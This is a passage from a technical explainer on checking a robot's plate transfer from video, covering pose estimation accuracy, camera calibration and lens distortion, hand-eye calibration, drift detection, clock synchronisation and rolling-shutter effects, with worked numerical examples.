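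Even the measuring program was much less accurate on harder clips. It placed the arm within 20 mm of its true position 78.5% of the time on the easier clips, but only 5.9% of the time on the harder ones, where the camera was 1.3 to 1.8 m from the robot's base. Dai and colleagues explain that the arm looks smaller from that distance, and that small errors in focal length, camera position and joint angles combine. The camera in the plate example is 1.5 m away, near the middle of that range.

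The errors also differ between joints. The first joint, which turns the whole arm on its base, was off by 13.4 degrees on the easier clips, and the fifth by 2.7. The base looks much the same from every side, so rotating it can look almost the same on video as rotating the first joint. In a fixed workcell, engineers can remove most of this uncertainty by bolting the base down and measuring its pose once. But if the base later shifts, the software will report a false joint angle.

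### HumanoidPose

Walking robots are even harder to track because they have no fixed base. In *Vision as Proprioception*, Jiang, Heyrman and colleagues (2026) describe HumanoidPose, a single model that uses video to estimate the joint angles of many humanoid robots and their positions in the room.

Nobody has a large collection of robot photographs labelled with exact joint angles, so the team generated synthetic images with known angles. They adapted recordings of human movement to sixteen robots between 0.60 and 1.78 m tall, then rendered 8,000 images of each robot with varied scenes, lighting and viewpoints, for a total of 128,000. The team took the part of the model that processes images from an earlier system for estimating human poses and left it unchanged.

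For each joint, the model receives 27 numbers from the robot's geometric description, such as the joint's axis, its position on the body and its limits. It combines them with the image to predict where the joint is within its permitted range. Because it works joint by joint, the same trained model can handle robots with different numbers of joints. It estimates the robot's distance from its known height and its apparent height in the image, then applies a learned correction for posture, since a crouching robot would otherwise look like a standing one farther away.

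The team tested HumanoidPose on real videos of three robots and used the robots' own encoder readings as the reference.

| Robot | Mean joint-angle error | Mean body-position error |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 7.10° | 3.81 cm |
| EngineAI PM01 | 5.65° | 2.60 cm |
| Fourier N1 | 8.62° | 5.18 cm |

The joint-angle errors were 18–32% lower than those of the best alternative on each robot. When the researchers left the G1 or the PM01 out of the pose model's training, the errors on those robots rose to about 11 degrees.

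An error of 7 degrees is larger than it sounds. At the end of a link 0.5 m long, it moves the tip by

500 mm × sin 7° = about 61 mm

To place the tip within 1 mm, the angle would have to be accurate to about 0.1 degrees. The average position errors in the table are smaller than 61 mm partly because they include parts close to the middle of the body, where a wrong joint angle hardly changes the calculated position.

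The table also leaves out where the robot is in the room. To calculate the position errors, the team placed the robot's root, the central part from which the model measures the others, at the same point in both the estimate and the reference. They tested the root's position separately on the G1 with motion capture and found a root-mean-square error of 23.4 cm. The median error was 11.3 cm, and 90% of frames were within 21.7 cm. Together, these figures imply a root-mean-square error of more than 50 cm in the worst tenth of frames. The team shifted and rotated each estimated path to fit the true one before measuring, so errors in absolute position could be larger. HumanoidPose can show that a robot crouched or raised an arm, but it can't reliably show which of two neighbouring slots the robot's hand reached.

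### Why a 3D printer is easier to read

The clearest evidence that video can capture a machine's path comes from a security study, *One Video to Steal Them All* (Chattopadhyay, Ceschin and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a recording of a 3D printer could reveal its print instructions. Each instruction sends the nozzle to a new position, usually in a straight line, with or without releasing plastic. The team recorded a 3D printer making 16 simple objects and trained a model on nine of them. The model takes 30 frames at a time and estimates where the nozzle is going and whether it is releasing plastic.

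The recovered instructions matched the originals with an average similarity of 90.87%, ranging from 83% to 97.3% across objects. This is possible because the printer can move in so few ways. Its nozzle travels along three axes above a bed 250 mm square, and in this study it rose in fixed steps of 0.3 mm. The layer number therefore gives the nozzle's height, and one camera can then locate the nozzle at the single point where the camera's line of sight to it crosses that layer. An arm on a fixed base has six or seven joint angles to recover, and the robots in the HumanoidPose study have 19 to 43, plus six more numbers for the position and orientation of the body.

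A path recovered with 91% similarity can still include a serious error. One recovered key scored 91.8% but had the wrong cuts along its blade. After further training on four other keys, the model recovered a different key that also scored 91.8%, and the printed copy opened the padlock. The score also ignores the object's location on the bed, because the comparison first shifts and rotates the two paths to align them. The model calculates the amount of plastic from the length of the path, so if a blocked nozzle followed the right path, the model would recover the same instructions as it would for a working one.

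Someone checking a print has an easier task than the researchers did, because they already have the job file and only need to compare the expected path with the observed one. But using a machine's known constraints to reconstruct its movement can hide faults. The researchers' software adds exactly 0.3 mm to the height whenever it detects a new layer, so it would record a faulty rise of 0.6 mm as normal. HumanoidPose never reports a joint angle outside the permitted range, even if the joint has broken. A checker should compare the raw measurements with the constraints before using the constraints to clean up the data.

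### What each method could settle about the plate

These accuracies determine which claims about the plate transfer each method can test from about 1.5 m away. Slots are 150 mm apart, so a position estimate that is off by less than 75 mm still identifies the right one. A plate with one edge raised 1 mm on the rim of its slot tilts by only 0.45 degrees.

| Claim | Methods that could settle it | Methods that could not |
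|---|---|---|
| The plate is in slot 3 | Slot labels in the same image, or a tag on the plate | Joint angles, with or without markers, since the hand may be empty |
| It is the right way round | A tag on the plate | The plate's outline, which looks the same after half a turn |
| It is within 5 mm of the centre | Marks beside the slot, with the height of the bench known | A single small tag, with typical errors of 17–33 mm |
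| It is level to within 1 mm | Possibly tilted tags, with a camera about 20 cm away | Any of these methods at 1.5 m |
| The arm followed the planned path to within a few centimetres | Markers on each link | A markerless estimate, at most camera distances |
| The plate travelled with the hand | A tag on the plate together with a marker on the hand | The arm's pose alone |

The simplest methods work best for checking the claims that most often matter. To find out which slot holds a plate, looking at the plate and the slot label works better than reconstructing the robot arm's seven joint angles and calculating where its hand was. Comparing two things in the same image also cancels much of the calibration error, because the error shifts both by nearly the same amount.

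A tag gives the pose of only the part it is attached to. If the tag is on the lid and the gripper moves the lid without the plate, the video will show the tag in slot 3 even though the samples are still in slot 1.

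## Camera calibration and lens distortion

To convert pixels into millimetres, software needs accurate values for the camera's internal and external parameters. The internal parameters are the focal length f, the image centre (u₀, v₀) and a few coefficients for lens distortion. The external parameters, R and t, give the camera's orientation and position relative to the bench or the robot. Moving the camera changes only the external parameters.

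### The checkerboard procedure

The usual way to measure the internal parameters comes from Zhang (1998), in *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration*, a Microsoft Research report that became a journal paper in 2000. Older methods needed an expensive object with two or three exactly perpendicular faces. Zhang's method needs only a flat pattern, which can come from a laser printer and be glued to a hard book cover. The procedure has six steps:

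1. Print a pattern, such as a checkerboard, and attach it to a flat surface.
2. Photograph it a few times at different tilts, moving either the board or the camera.
3. Find the corners of the squares in each photograph.
4. Calculate a first estimate of the focal length, the image centre and the board's pose in each photograph, ignoring distortion.
5. Estimate the distortion coefficients from the differences that remain.
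6. Adjust all the numbers together until the calculated corner positions are as close as possible to the observed ones.

A photograph of a flat board gives eight independent numbers, six of which are needed to determine the board's position and orientation. That leaves two to constrain the camera. Zhang's model has five internal parameters besides distortion, so it needs at least three photographs, with the board tilted differently in each. A photograph in which the board is parallel to its position in an earlier one adds no new constraint.

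In Zhang's simulations with three views, corner positions that were off by about half a pixel led to focal length errors below 0.3% and image centre errors of about one pixel. In the plate example, a 0.3% error in focal length changes a distance calculated from the plate's apparent size by about 4.5 mm.

### Reprojection error

The standard measure of a calibration is its reprojection error. Software uses the fitted parameters to calculate where each corner should appear, then measures how far away the corner actually appeared:

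reprojection error = √(sum of squared distances ÷ number of corners)

*Long-Range depth estimation using learning based Hybrid Distortion Model for CCTV cameras* (2025) states that a good calibration generally has an error below one pixel. But the last step of Zhang's procedure chooses the parameters that minimize this error. A low error therefore shows that the parameters fit the photographs, but they can still be wrong.

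Suppose a printer shrinks the calibration board by 2% and nobody measures the squares. The software then uses a square size that is too large and places the board 2% too far away, at about 1,530 mm instead of 1,500 mm. The reprojection error does not change, because the corners fit just as well as before. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) lists wrong print scale among the common human errors in calibration, along with boards that aren't flat and corners that cover too little of the image.

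Even with a perfect target, a calibration with lower reprojection error in pixels can have a larger error in millimetres. Ruppel, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reprojection Error*, simulated calibrations with a flat board and with a 20-sided solid covered in rings. With 120 images, the flat board had the lower reprojection error, at 0.125 pixels against 0.135. But when they traced the line of sight from each pixel back to the target and measured its distance from the correct point, the error was 0.043 mm for the flat board and 0.026 mm for the solid. In real photographs, flat boards did best on every measure because the 3D-printed solids were not accurate enough.

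Repeating the whole calibration gives a better idea of its uncertainty than reprojection error does. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) reports an average reprojection error of 0.58 pixels, after discarding points that were off by more than four pixels. Across five calibrations of that system, the calculated camera poses differed by an average of 2.16 mm and 0.21 degrees. For a camera 1.5 m from the plate, a 0.21-degree difference alone would move the measured position by 5.5 mm.

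### Lens distortion and the edges of the image

Most lens distortion is radial, which means that it moves points straight towards or away from the image centre. Zhang's formula uses normalised coordinates, x = X ÷ Z and y = Y ÷ Z, which are distances from the image centre in pixels divided by the focal length. With r² = x² + y², a point that an ideal lens would place at x appears at

x′ = x × (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

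and the same factor applies to y. The coefficients k₁ and k₂ describe the lens. The first term usually dominates, so the example here leaves out k₂.

Take k₁ = −0.2, a moderate inward bend, and a point at r = 0.5. In the plate example, that is 700 pixels from the image centre, or 750 mm from the line of sight on a surface that squarely faces the camera. The point moves inward by

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.025

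Multiplying by the focal length of 1,400 pixels gives a shift of 35 pixels, and multiplying by the distance of 1,500 mm gives 37.5 mm. If the software doesn't correct for distortion, it will report the plate that far from its true position.

The shift caused by lens distortion grows with the cube of the distance from the centre of the image, so a calibration that works near the centre can fail at the edges. For example, if all the calibration photographs show the board within 280 pixels of the centre, the software could estimate the distortion coefficient k₁ as −0.15 instead of −0.2.

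| Distance from image centre | Shift with no correction | Error left by k₁ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 280 pixels | 2.2 pixels, 2.4 mm | 0.6 pixels, 0.6 mm |
| 700 pixels | 35 pixels, 37.5 mm | 9 pixels, 9 mm |
| 1,101 pixels (the corner) | 136 pixels, 146 mm | 34 pixels, 37 mm |

Where the calibration board appeared, the image positions predicted by the two distortion coefficients differ by at most 0.6 pixels, and a slightly different focal length could offset part of that difference. Either coefficient would give a reprojection error below one pixel. Near the corner, the wrong coefficient leaves an error of 37 mm, and the calibration photographs contain no evidence of it.

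To prevent this, whoever calibrates the camera should hold the board in every part of the image where the plate may appear, including the corners. They can then check the calibration with a separate test board. *Martine* (2026), a benchmark for 3D reconstruction, includes a checkerboard in the calibration photographs but does not use it for the calibration itself. Over 6,480 corners, the average error on that board was 0.542 pixels, about 0.04 mm, and the largest was 1.489 pixels. The images were 9,568 pixels wide, so the error in millimetres would be larger with an ordinary video camera, but the same test works with any camera.

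Copying coefficients between programs can also cause errors. Zhang's formula converts ideal positions into distorted ones. The polynomial formula used in *Uncertainty-Aware Hand–Eye Calibration* (Ulrich and Hillemann, 2023) does the reverse, so its main coefficient has the opposite sign for the same lens. If someone enters k₁ = −0.2 from Zhang's formula into a program that uses the reverse formula with the same units, the "correction" moves the point farther inward, and the error grows from 35 pixels to about 65.

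### A knocked camera

The external parameters are easier to spoil, because somebody only has to bump the camera. If the camera turns by 0.5 degrees and the software keeps using the old orientation, the plate's measured position shifts by

1,500 mm × tan 0.5° = about 13 mm

A turn that small is hard to notice because the free end of a 100 mm camera bracket would move by less than 1 mm.

The size of the error depends on how the camera moved. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a robot for biology experiments, derives a two-part upper limit on this error. The part caused by a turn grows in proportion to the object's distance, while the part caused by a sideways slip is the same at every distance. *On the covariance of X in AX = XB* (2017) calculates that an orientation error of just 0.05 degrees shifts the measured position of an object 70 cm away by 0.6 mm, which exceeds the 0.5 mm tolerance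 for drilling holes in an aircraft fuselage.

With a 13 mm error, the camera can still show which slot the plate is in, but it can't show that the plate is within 5 mm of the slot's centre unless the software measures the plate's position against marks beside the slot.

### Calibrating the camera from the robot

Comparing positions in a video with positions in a controller log requires one more conversion, from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. Engineers usually obtain it through hand-eye calibration, in which the arm holds a pattern in front of the external camera in a series of poses. Every pair of poses gives two descriptions of the same movement: A is the movement according to the controller, and B is the movement according to the camera. The unknown X is the camera's pose relative to the robot's base. The three must satisfy

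A × X = X × B

The equation means that converting a point into robot coordinates and then applying the controller's movement must give the same result as applying the camera's movement and then converting. Software searches for the X that comes closest to satisfying the equation for all the movements.

For verification, the weak point is A, the robot's pose, because it comes from the controller that the camera is supposed to check. Ulrich and Hillemann write that traditional methods assume this pose is accurate. A modern industrial arm typically returns to the same pose within 0.02 to 0.15 mm, but that pose may be 0.1 to 5.0 mm from the one specified. Taking more photographs does not average these errors away. *Optimal Uncertainty-Aware Calibration for the AX=YB Problem* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the errors depend systematically on the arm's pose and are not independent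 random noise.

Hand-eye calibration can absorb some of these errors into its estimate of the camera pose. Cui and colleagues describe a case involving the da Vinci Research Kit, a retired surgical robot that more than 40 research groups use. Its encoders measure only changes in angle, so the controller must establish each joint's starting angle whenever it powers on. If the first joint's starting angle is wrong, hand-eye calibration produces a camera pose that is rotated by the same amount. The two errors cancel, so the tool's position relative to the camera is correct even though its position relative to the base is wrong.

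An error in the second joint can't be hidden this way, because the rotation needed to cancel it changes whenever the first joint moves. On a simulated path of 1,000 points, each degree of error in the second joint added about 3.4 mm of position error.

In the plate example, if the first joint's reading is wrong by one degree and slot 3 is 600 mm from the joint's axis, the hand is about 10 mm from its logged position. If the engineers calibrated the camera from this arm, the camera's coordinates are also rotated by one degree, so the video matches the log even though both are off by about 10 mm relative to the bench.

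Industrial robots have the same problem as surgical ones. *SCALAR* (2018) calibrated a six-joint Denso arm against three flat surfaces and found that the arm's base could shift freely in the calculation as long as the surfaces shifted with it. The paper extends this result to most industrial arms with the same structure.

Richter, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic Tool Tracking under Partially Visible Kinematic Chain*, prove that if the camera sees only the far end of an arm, its images cannot separate errors in the hidden joints from an error in the camera's pose, because infinitely many combinations would produce the same picture. They combine all these errors into a single correction and keep updating it from the images. This is useful for steering a tool, but in a system meant to detect faults, the correction would compensate for a joint's slip as it happened and so hide it.

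Calibrating the camera from the robot only once is safer because the calibration can hide only errors that exist at that time. If a robot joint slips a week later, the video will no longer match the log. But if someone responds by calibrating the camera from the robot again, the new calibration will hide the slip.

Several recent methods allow for error in the robot's reported positions. Chen and colleagues estimate the robot's uncertainty relative to the camera's, and report at least 67% better accuracy than existing methods on synthetic data with high uncertainty. In simulations for *AnchorHEC* (2026), allowing for error in the robot's positions cut the average error in camera position from 6.53 to 1.11 cm in room scenes but raised it from 0.97 to 1.31 cm in tabletop scenes.

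Such methods can reduce the effect of errors that vary from pose to pose, but they cannot recover a constant error in the first joint from these data alone. An accurate arm with the camera in a slightly different place would produce the same photographs and joint readings.

### Surveyed targets

The missing information has to come from outside the robot. If an engineer locates the camera from separately measured marks on the bench, they must also measure the robot's base with the same instrument. Otherwise, there is no independent way to convert the log's coordinates into the bench's. With both measurements, the one-degree error in the first joint appears as a 10 mm disagreement between the video and the log.

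Professional surveying equipment is expensive. *Boxi* (Frey, Tuna and colleagues, 2025), which describes a sensor unit for mobile robots, lists a total station at $50,000. A total station is a surveyor's instrument that measures the direction and distance of a reflector. The small reflecting prism costs another $1,000 and is accurate to about 2 mm, which is good enough to check whether a plate is within 5 mm of the centre but not whether it is level to within 1 mm. Laser trackers are more precise, but Ulrich and Hillemann call robot calibration with such instruments expensive and time-consuming. Somebody must also repeat the survey if the bench or the robot's base moves.

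On a small bench, precise machining could replace much of the surveying. Frey and colleagues milled their unit's housing from a single aluminium block to a precision of 0.05 mm, which helped fix the positions of its sensors. A base plate machined to similar precision could hold the slots, marks and robot in known positions.

Smith and colleagues put a marker on the robot's base, which is a cheaper way to locate the camera. Its errors of 5.3 mm in position and 0.21 degrees in rotation could add up to about 11 mm at 1.5 m, so a check that relies on it would probably miss the one-degree joint error.

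### Testing against a known reference

After calibration, a system still needs to be tested with an object whose dimensions are known more accurately than the system can measure them. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating the Performance of Optical Tracking Systems* (E3064, 2016) describes such a test for systems that track moving objects with cameras. The test object is a stiff bar 300 mm long with a cluster of markers at each end. An operator moves it through the whole working space at about walking speed, back and forth in two directions, and repeats the pattern with the bar in three orientations.

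The tracking system measures the pose of both ends of the rigid bar throughout. The true distance and angle between the ends never change, so any difference from the reference values is an error. The reference instrument must have at most a tenth of the uncertainty of the system being tested. The results include the root-mean-square error, the largest error and the limits within which 50%, 95% and 99.7% of the errors fall. The 95% and 99.7% limits are the most useful for verification, since the average error can be low even when errors are large in one part of the workspace.

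The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped develop the tools and the procedure. Earlier tests used only stationary objects, which was not enough for systems that guide driverless forklifts. *Dynamic Metrology and ASTM E57.02 Dynamic Measurement Standard* (Bostelman, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments on a 12-camera tracking system, using a test object that the researchers had first checked with a coordinate measuring machine.

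The bar test is good at exposing lens distortion. With k₁ = −0.2 left uncorrected, a 300 mm bar that points towards the image centre and has its middle at r = 0.5 would measure about 254 mm. But the test cannot detect an error in the camera's assumed position in the room. If a knock shifts every measurement by 13 mm, both ends of the bar shift together and the measured length stays correct. The test also misses an error that the calibration absorbed from the robot, for the same reason.

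A plate check therefore needs a second test. Someone places a plate at several surveyed positions, including some near the edges of the image, and compares the measured coordinates with the surveyed ones.

ASTM International withdrew E3064 in 2025, so a supplier can no longer cite it as a current standard. The procedure is still usable, but its smallest test space, 3 m by 2 m by 2 m, is larger than the area the camera in the plate example can see.

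### Catching drift

Passing these tests shows that a system was accurate when it was tested, but Cui and colleagues warn that a camera's own heat, vibration or mechanical shocks can later change its internal parameters. Refocusing also changes the image centre and the distortion, so an external camera used for measurement should have its autofocus switched off and its focus ring locked.

The simplest safeguard is to leave several fixed marks in view permanently. Before each job, software finds the marks in the image and compares their positions with those it recorded at calibration. The pattern of movement suggests the cause:

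| Movement of the marks | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All move about 12 pixels in the same direction | The camera has turned by 0.5 degrees, or slid sideways by about 13 mm |
| All circle the image centre, by 6 pixels at a distance of 700 | The camera has twisted by 0.5 degrees about its line of sight |
| All move away from the centre, by 7 pixels at a distance of 700 | The focal length has grown by 1%, or the camera has moved about 15 mm closer |
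| One moves and the rest stay still | Someone has moved that mark |

The marks should be spread across the image, because a single mark at the centre would barely move if the camera twisted or its focal length changed. They should also sit at different distances from the camera, so that a turn can be distinguished from a sideways slip. A slip moves near marks more than far ones, while a turn moves them all by almost the same number of pixels. If software can locate the marks to within half a pixel, it can detect a turn of about 0.02 degrees, or roughly 0.5 mm at the plate.

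If the marks have shifted in the image, the software can recalculate the camera's pose from their surveyed positions without using the robot. If the focus has changed, the camera needs a new checkerboard calibration. The software should save the marks' image positions with each video, so that a reviewer who finds a 13 mm disagreement between the video and the log months later can check whether the camera had moved.

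## Timestamps, exposure and rolling shutter

A calibrated camera can show where a plate was, but comparing its path with the controller log also requires knowing when it was there. If the camera and controller clocks differ, their recorded positions for any moving object will differ too, even if both measured position perfectly.

### What a timestamp refers to

A camera collects light for a few milliseconds, reads out the image and sends it to a computer. The frame's timestamp can refer to any point in that process, and published robot recordings differ in which point they use. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson et al., 2025), a set of recordings from a forest robot, defines an image's timestamp as the start of its exposure. *GrandTour* (Tuna, Frey et al., 2025) uses the middle of the exposure, and for rolling-shutter cameras the middle of the exposure of the middle row. *RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj et al.,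 2026), which describes a hat with six cameras, uses the end of the exposure.

The plate in the running example moves 4 mm between the start and end of an 8 ms exposure. With automatic exposure, the camera lengthens the exposure when the room gets darker. If exposures start at regular intervals, a timestamp taken at the end of each exposure moves later as the light fades. Fixing the exposure time prevents this.

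The error is larger when the computer timestamps the image after it arrives. The forest robot's stereo camera worked this way, and its timestamps were 51.48 ms late on average. Timestamps from two motion sensors connected by USB were 56 and 60 ms late. Tuna and colleagues warn that one of their USB cameras has unreliable timestamps and no timing for individual rows.

The log's times are ambiguous too. "Plate placed, 12.400 s" might record when the controller sent the command to open the gripper, when the motor reading came back, or when the software wrote the line.

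Even if both records refer to the same event, their clocks may differ. Meyer, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *ROCSYNC*, describe the relationship with two numbers:

reference time = α × camera time + β

Here β is the offset between the two clocks when the camera's clock reads zero, and α is the drift, which equals 1 if the clocks run at the same rate. The clock in Ali and colleagues' hat may run fast or slow by up to 1.81 parts per million, or about 6.5 ms per hour. GoPro reports that its sports cameras develop a noticeable offset 60 to 90 minutes after synchronisation.

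### From milliseconds to millimetres

The effect of a timing error on a moving object is simple to calculate:

position error = speed × time error

At 0.5 m/s, an offset of 50 ms moves the plate's apparent position by

0.5 m/s × 0.050 s = 25 mm

A stationary plate has no such error, so checking which slot it ended up in doesn't require accurate clocks. Checking its path does.

Subtracting the average delay doesn't correct for variation between frames. The delay of the forest robot's camera had a standard deviation of 8.78 ms. For the plate, the same variation would leave a typical error of 4.4 mm in each frame.

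When the arm reverses, an offset caused by a timing error changes sides, while one caused by a calibration error stays the same. Suppose the arm moves a plate at 0.5 m/s in both directions, and the plate appears in the video 30 mm to the right of its logged position on the way out and 20 mm to the left on the way back. The calibration error is the average of +30 and −20, which is 5 mm to the right. The timing error accounts for half the difference, 25 mm, which corresponds to 50 ms at that speed.

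The clocks should be set from something other than the movement under test. Correcting them by shifting the video until the arm's path in the video matches the log can hide a fault. If the log records commanded positions and the arm follows late, the delay looks exactly like a clock offset, and the shift would remove it.

### Synchronising the clocks

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A computer sends a request at time T₁ on its own clock. The server receives it at T₂ and replies at T₃ on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at T₄ on the computer's clock. The computer then calculates how far its clock is behind:

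offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) ÷ 2

Synchronizing clocks by exchanging network messages assumes that the messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction takes 10 ms longer, the estimated clock offset is wrong by 5 ms. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) reduces such errors by having the network hardware record when messages pass. Every device on the route should support PTP. Boxan and colleagues connected one computer through a switch that did not, and warn that this may have added delay.

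Tuna and colleagues report timestamp accuracies ranging from nanoseconds with PTP to milliseconds where software assigned the times. Frey and colleagues, who built the sensor unit on that robot, report 10 microseconds to 5 milliseconds, depending on the sensor. The Tuna and Boxan teams both took their reference time from a satellite receiver, so it does not depend on the robot's controller.

Cameras with synchronised clocks can still take pictures at different moments. At 30 frames per second, the closest frames from two cameras can be 16.7 ms apart, during which the plate moves about 8 mm. That matters when software combines two views to calculate distance. A shared hardware trigger avoids this by sending one electrical pulse to all the cameras. Ali and colleagues' hat sends such a pulse to its six global-shutter cameras, and the measured offset between them was 0 ms at the resolution of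 the timestamps. But a trigger aligns the cameras only with one another. The hat's drift of 6.5 ms per hour affects all six equally, so their timestamps could match one another exactly and still drift away from those in a controller log.

Filming a clock also measures the delay inside the camera system. Boxan and colleagues found the 51.48 ms delay by filming a screen for 15 minutes while it displayed a stream of matrix barcodes, each containing the current time. Software later subtracted the time in each barcode, plus the time needed to generate it, from the frame's timestamp. The screen may have caused some of the variation in the measured delay, since a typical 60 Hz display changes its picture only every 16.7 ms.

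### The RocSync clock

Meyer and colleagues' device, RocSync, uses a circuit board instead of a screen. The board is 25 cm square, costs about $20 and has a ring of 100 LEDs. The LEDs light up one at a time, in order, for a millisecond each, so a full turn takes 100 ms. A separate row of 16 LEDs counts the completed turns in binary.

A camera that photographs the ring collects light throughout its exposure, so the picture shows an arc of lit LEDs. One end of the arc marks the start of the exposure and the other marks the end. In the paper's example, the counter reads 12 and the arc runs from LED 40 to LED 57:

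start = 12 × 100 + 40 = 1,240 ms

end = 12 × 100 + 57 = 1,257 ms

The exposure therefore lasted about 17 ms. A fiducial marker in the middle of the board and an LED at each corner let the software correct for the viewing angle before it reads the lights. The software rejects a frame if the counter changed during the exposure or if the marker fills less than 0.2% of the image.

Someone holds the device in front of each camera for a few seconds at the beginning and end of the recording. The software uses these readings to calculate each camera's offset and drift, and then the time of every frame in between. The cameras don't need overlapping views.

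The team tested the method with two cameras joined by a trigger cable, so the correct difference between their frame times was zero. Over five 14-minute recordings, the root-mean-square error ranged from 0.38 to 1.94 ms and averaged 1.34 ms, equivalent to 0.7 mm of plate movement. The team attributes most of the remaining error to the cameras' rolling shutters.

They also compared several methods by filming a fast-moving checkerboard with two GoPro cameras and measuring how well the views fitted together. At 30 frames per second, the average reprojection error was:

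| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| LED clock, with positions interpolated between frames | 1.0 pixel |
| LED clock, using the nearest frames | 3.1 pixels |
| Switching the room light off and on | 3.1 pixels |
| Clapping | 11.3 pixels |
| Camera clocks set from a barcode on a phone | 54.6 pixels |

Without interpolation, the LED clock did no better than a light switch. However, the clock shows how far apart in time the frames are, so software can estimate where the checkerboard was between them. The room had a single lamp that came on almost instantly, which favoured the light switch. Sound is less suitable for large rooms because it takes about 30 ms to travel 10 m. In its documentation, GoPro promises only that the barcode method is accurate to within 50 ms.

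The calculation also assumes that no frames are missing. One of 73 surgical recordings failed to synchronise because a camera had dropped frames. If software works out times by counting frames, each lost frame adds 33 ms of error to every later time, equivalent to 17 mm of plate movement.

The video still has to be connected to the controller log. One way is to mount a small lamp beside the independent LED clock and have the controller switch it on and off, logging the time of each change. Comparing the logged times with the clock readings in the video then reveals any error in the controller's clock.

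### What happens between exposures

At 30 frames per second with an exposure of 8.3 ms, each row of the sensor collects light for only a quarter of the time. It then records nothing for 25 ms, while the plate moves 12.5 mm. An event that fits entirely within this gap leaves no direct trace. For an event shorter than the gap, the chance of missing it completely is

(gap − duration of event) ÷ time between frames

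If the robot's hand touches a neighbouring bottle for 10 ms, the chance that the touch falls entirely between exposures is (25 − 10) ÷ 33.3, or 45%. Later frames might show that the bottle has moved, but not what moved it. If the bottle rocks and settles back, the video may show no sign of the touch.

A longer exposure shortens the gap but increases motion blur. At 8.3 ms, the moving plate blurs across about 4 mm, or 4 pixels. If a 35 mm tag is eight squares across, each square is also about 4 pixels wide, so the blur smears each square into the next and the software may be unable to read the code.

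If the plate moves at constant speed, the centre of its streak shows where it was in the middle of the exposure. Pairing that position with a timestamp from the start of the exposure introduces an error of about 2 mm. The length of the streak divided by the exposure time gives the speed, but a single streak looks the same whether the plate was moving left or right.

A shorter exposure is usually better for measuring position, although it needs more light. Boxan and colleagues used a fixed 3 ms exposure and extra lighting when they calibrated their camera against the motion sensors. At 3 ms, the plate's streak would be 1.5 mm long. Shortening both the exposure and the gap between exposures requires a higher frame rate.

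### How a rolling shutter distorts movement

Each row of a rolling-shutter frame has its own time:

time of row = time of first row + row number × readout time ÷ number of rows

With a readout time of 20 ms and 1,080 rows, the camera reads consecutive rows 18.5 microseconds apart. If the plate and the gripper holding it span 200 rows, the camera records the lowest of those rows 3.7 ms after the highest. At 0.5 m/s, the plate and gripper move about 1.9 mm sideways in that time, so they appear to lean in the image. The plate alone covers at most about 119 rows, so its skew is at most about 1.1 mm.

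A rolling shutter can make the plate appear to slip when it hasn't. Suppose a checker compares a marker on the hand with a tag on the plate 200 rows below it. When the arm moves right, the plate appears 1.9 mm too far to the right relative to the hand, and when the arm moves left, the error reverses. Without a correction, the checker cannot reliably detect a slip of less than about 2 mm while the arm is moving.

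Movement up or down the image changes an object's apparent length instead. If the plate moves down the image while the camera reads the rows from top to bottom, the plate travels a little farther before the camera reaches its lower edge:

apparent length = true length ÷ (1 − object's speed ÷ scanning speed)

The plate moves at about 467 rows per second and the camera scans 54,000 rows per second, so the plate looks 0.9% longer. That is only about one pixel, but it makes a distance calculated from the plate's length about 13 mm too short.

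The effect is largest between the top and bottom of the frame, which the camera records 20 ms apart. If software uses the first row's time for the whole frame, a plate at the bottom will appear 10 mm farther along than expected. Using the middle row's time limits the error to about 5 mm in either direction.

To correct this, the software needs the readout time, which manufacturers don't always publish. Meingast, Geyer and Sastry measured it in *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* (2005) by removing the lens and placing a flashing LED in front of the sensor. Rows exposed while the LED was on came out bright and the others dark, producing horizontal bands. The time per row is the time between flashes divided by the number of rows from one bright band to the next. With the example camera, an LED flashing 500 times a second would produce a bright band every 108 rows. At 15 frames per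 second, the team measured 0.29 ms per row against an expected 0.28 ms, but their stated uncertainty of 0.50 ms is larger than the measurement.

### When the correction is worthwhile

Meingast and colleagues suggest ignoring the rolling shutter if its effect is smaller than one pixel, since errors in locating points are often about that large. For the plate, one pixel is 1.1 mm and the readout takes 20 ms, so the effect stays below one pixel only at speeds under about 54 mm/s. The plate moves at 0.5 m/s, more than nine times that speed.

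One simulation tested rolling-shutter correction using 100 random points about 10 m from two cameras running at 15 frames per second. The cameras moved at 1.9 to 7.5 km/h, and the simulation added errors of 0.5 to 4.7 pixels to the points. The correction improved the results at high speeds or with small point errors, but made little difference at low speeds with large point errors.

The simplest correction for an external camera is to give each measured point the time its row was captured before comparing it with the log. This takes almost no computation. A global-shutter camera avoids rolling-shutter distortion, but it can still have motion blur and clock errors.

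### Speed from a single image

If the software has the plate's true shape, it can also use the skew to estimate how the plate moved during the readout. Lee and Yoon (2017), in *Inertial-aided Rolling Shutter Relative Pose Estimation*, credit Ait-Aider and colleagues with a method that estimates the pose and speed of a fast-moving object this way, from one image and a set of points whose positions on the object are known.

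In the plate example, a skew of 1.9 mm over 3.7 ms gives a speed of 0.5 m/s. An error of one pixel in the skew changes that result by 0.29 m/s, more than half the true speed. When the speed is measured from a pair of frames, the same error changes it by only about 0.03 m/s. Skew in a single image is therefore an imprecise measure of speed at this distance, but it could show that an arm was moving fast when a recording has only one usable frame.

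*Single-View Rolling-Shutter SfM* (Errázuriz Muñoz, Kiehn et al., 2026) studies what can be learned from a single image when the scene's shape is unknown. It considers a moving camera and a still scene, but the geometry also applies to a rigid object moving in front of a fixed camera, because only the relative motion matters. Straight edges generally appear as curves in the image, and these curves contain information about the motion.

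Sliding a straight edge along its own length doesn't change its image, so the plate's long edges can't be used to detect movement in that direction. Steady movement in a straight line is also difficult to recover from unrelated edges, because almost any assumed motion would produce the same curve from some straight edge. Parallel edges in one plane, such as those of a plate, provide some of the missing information.

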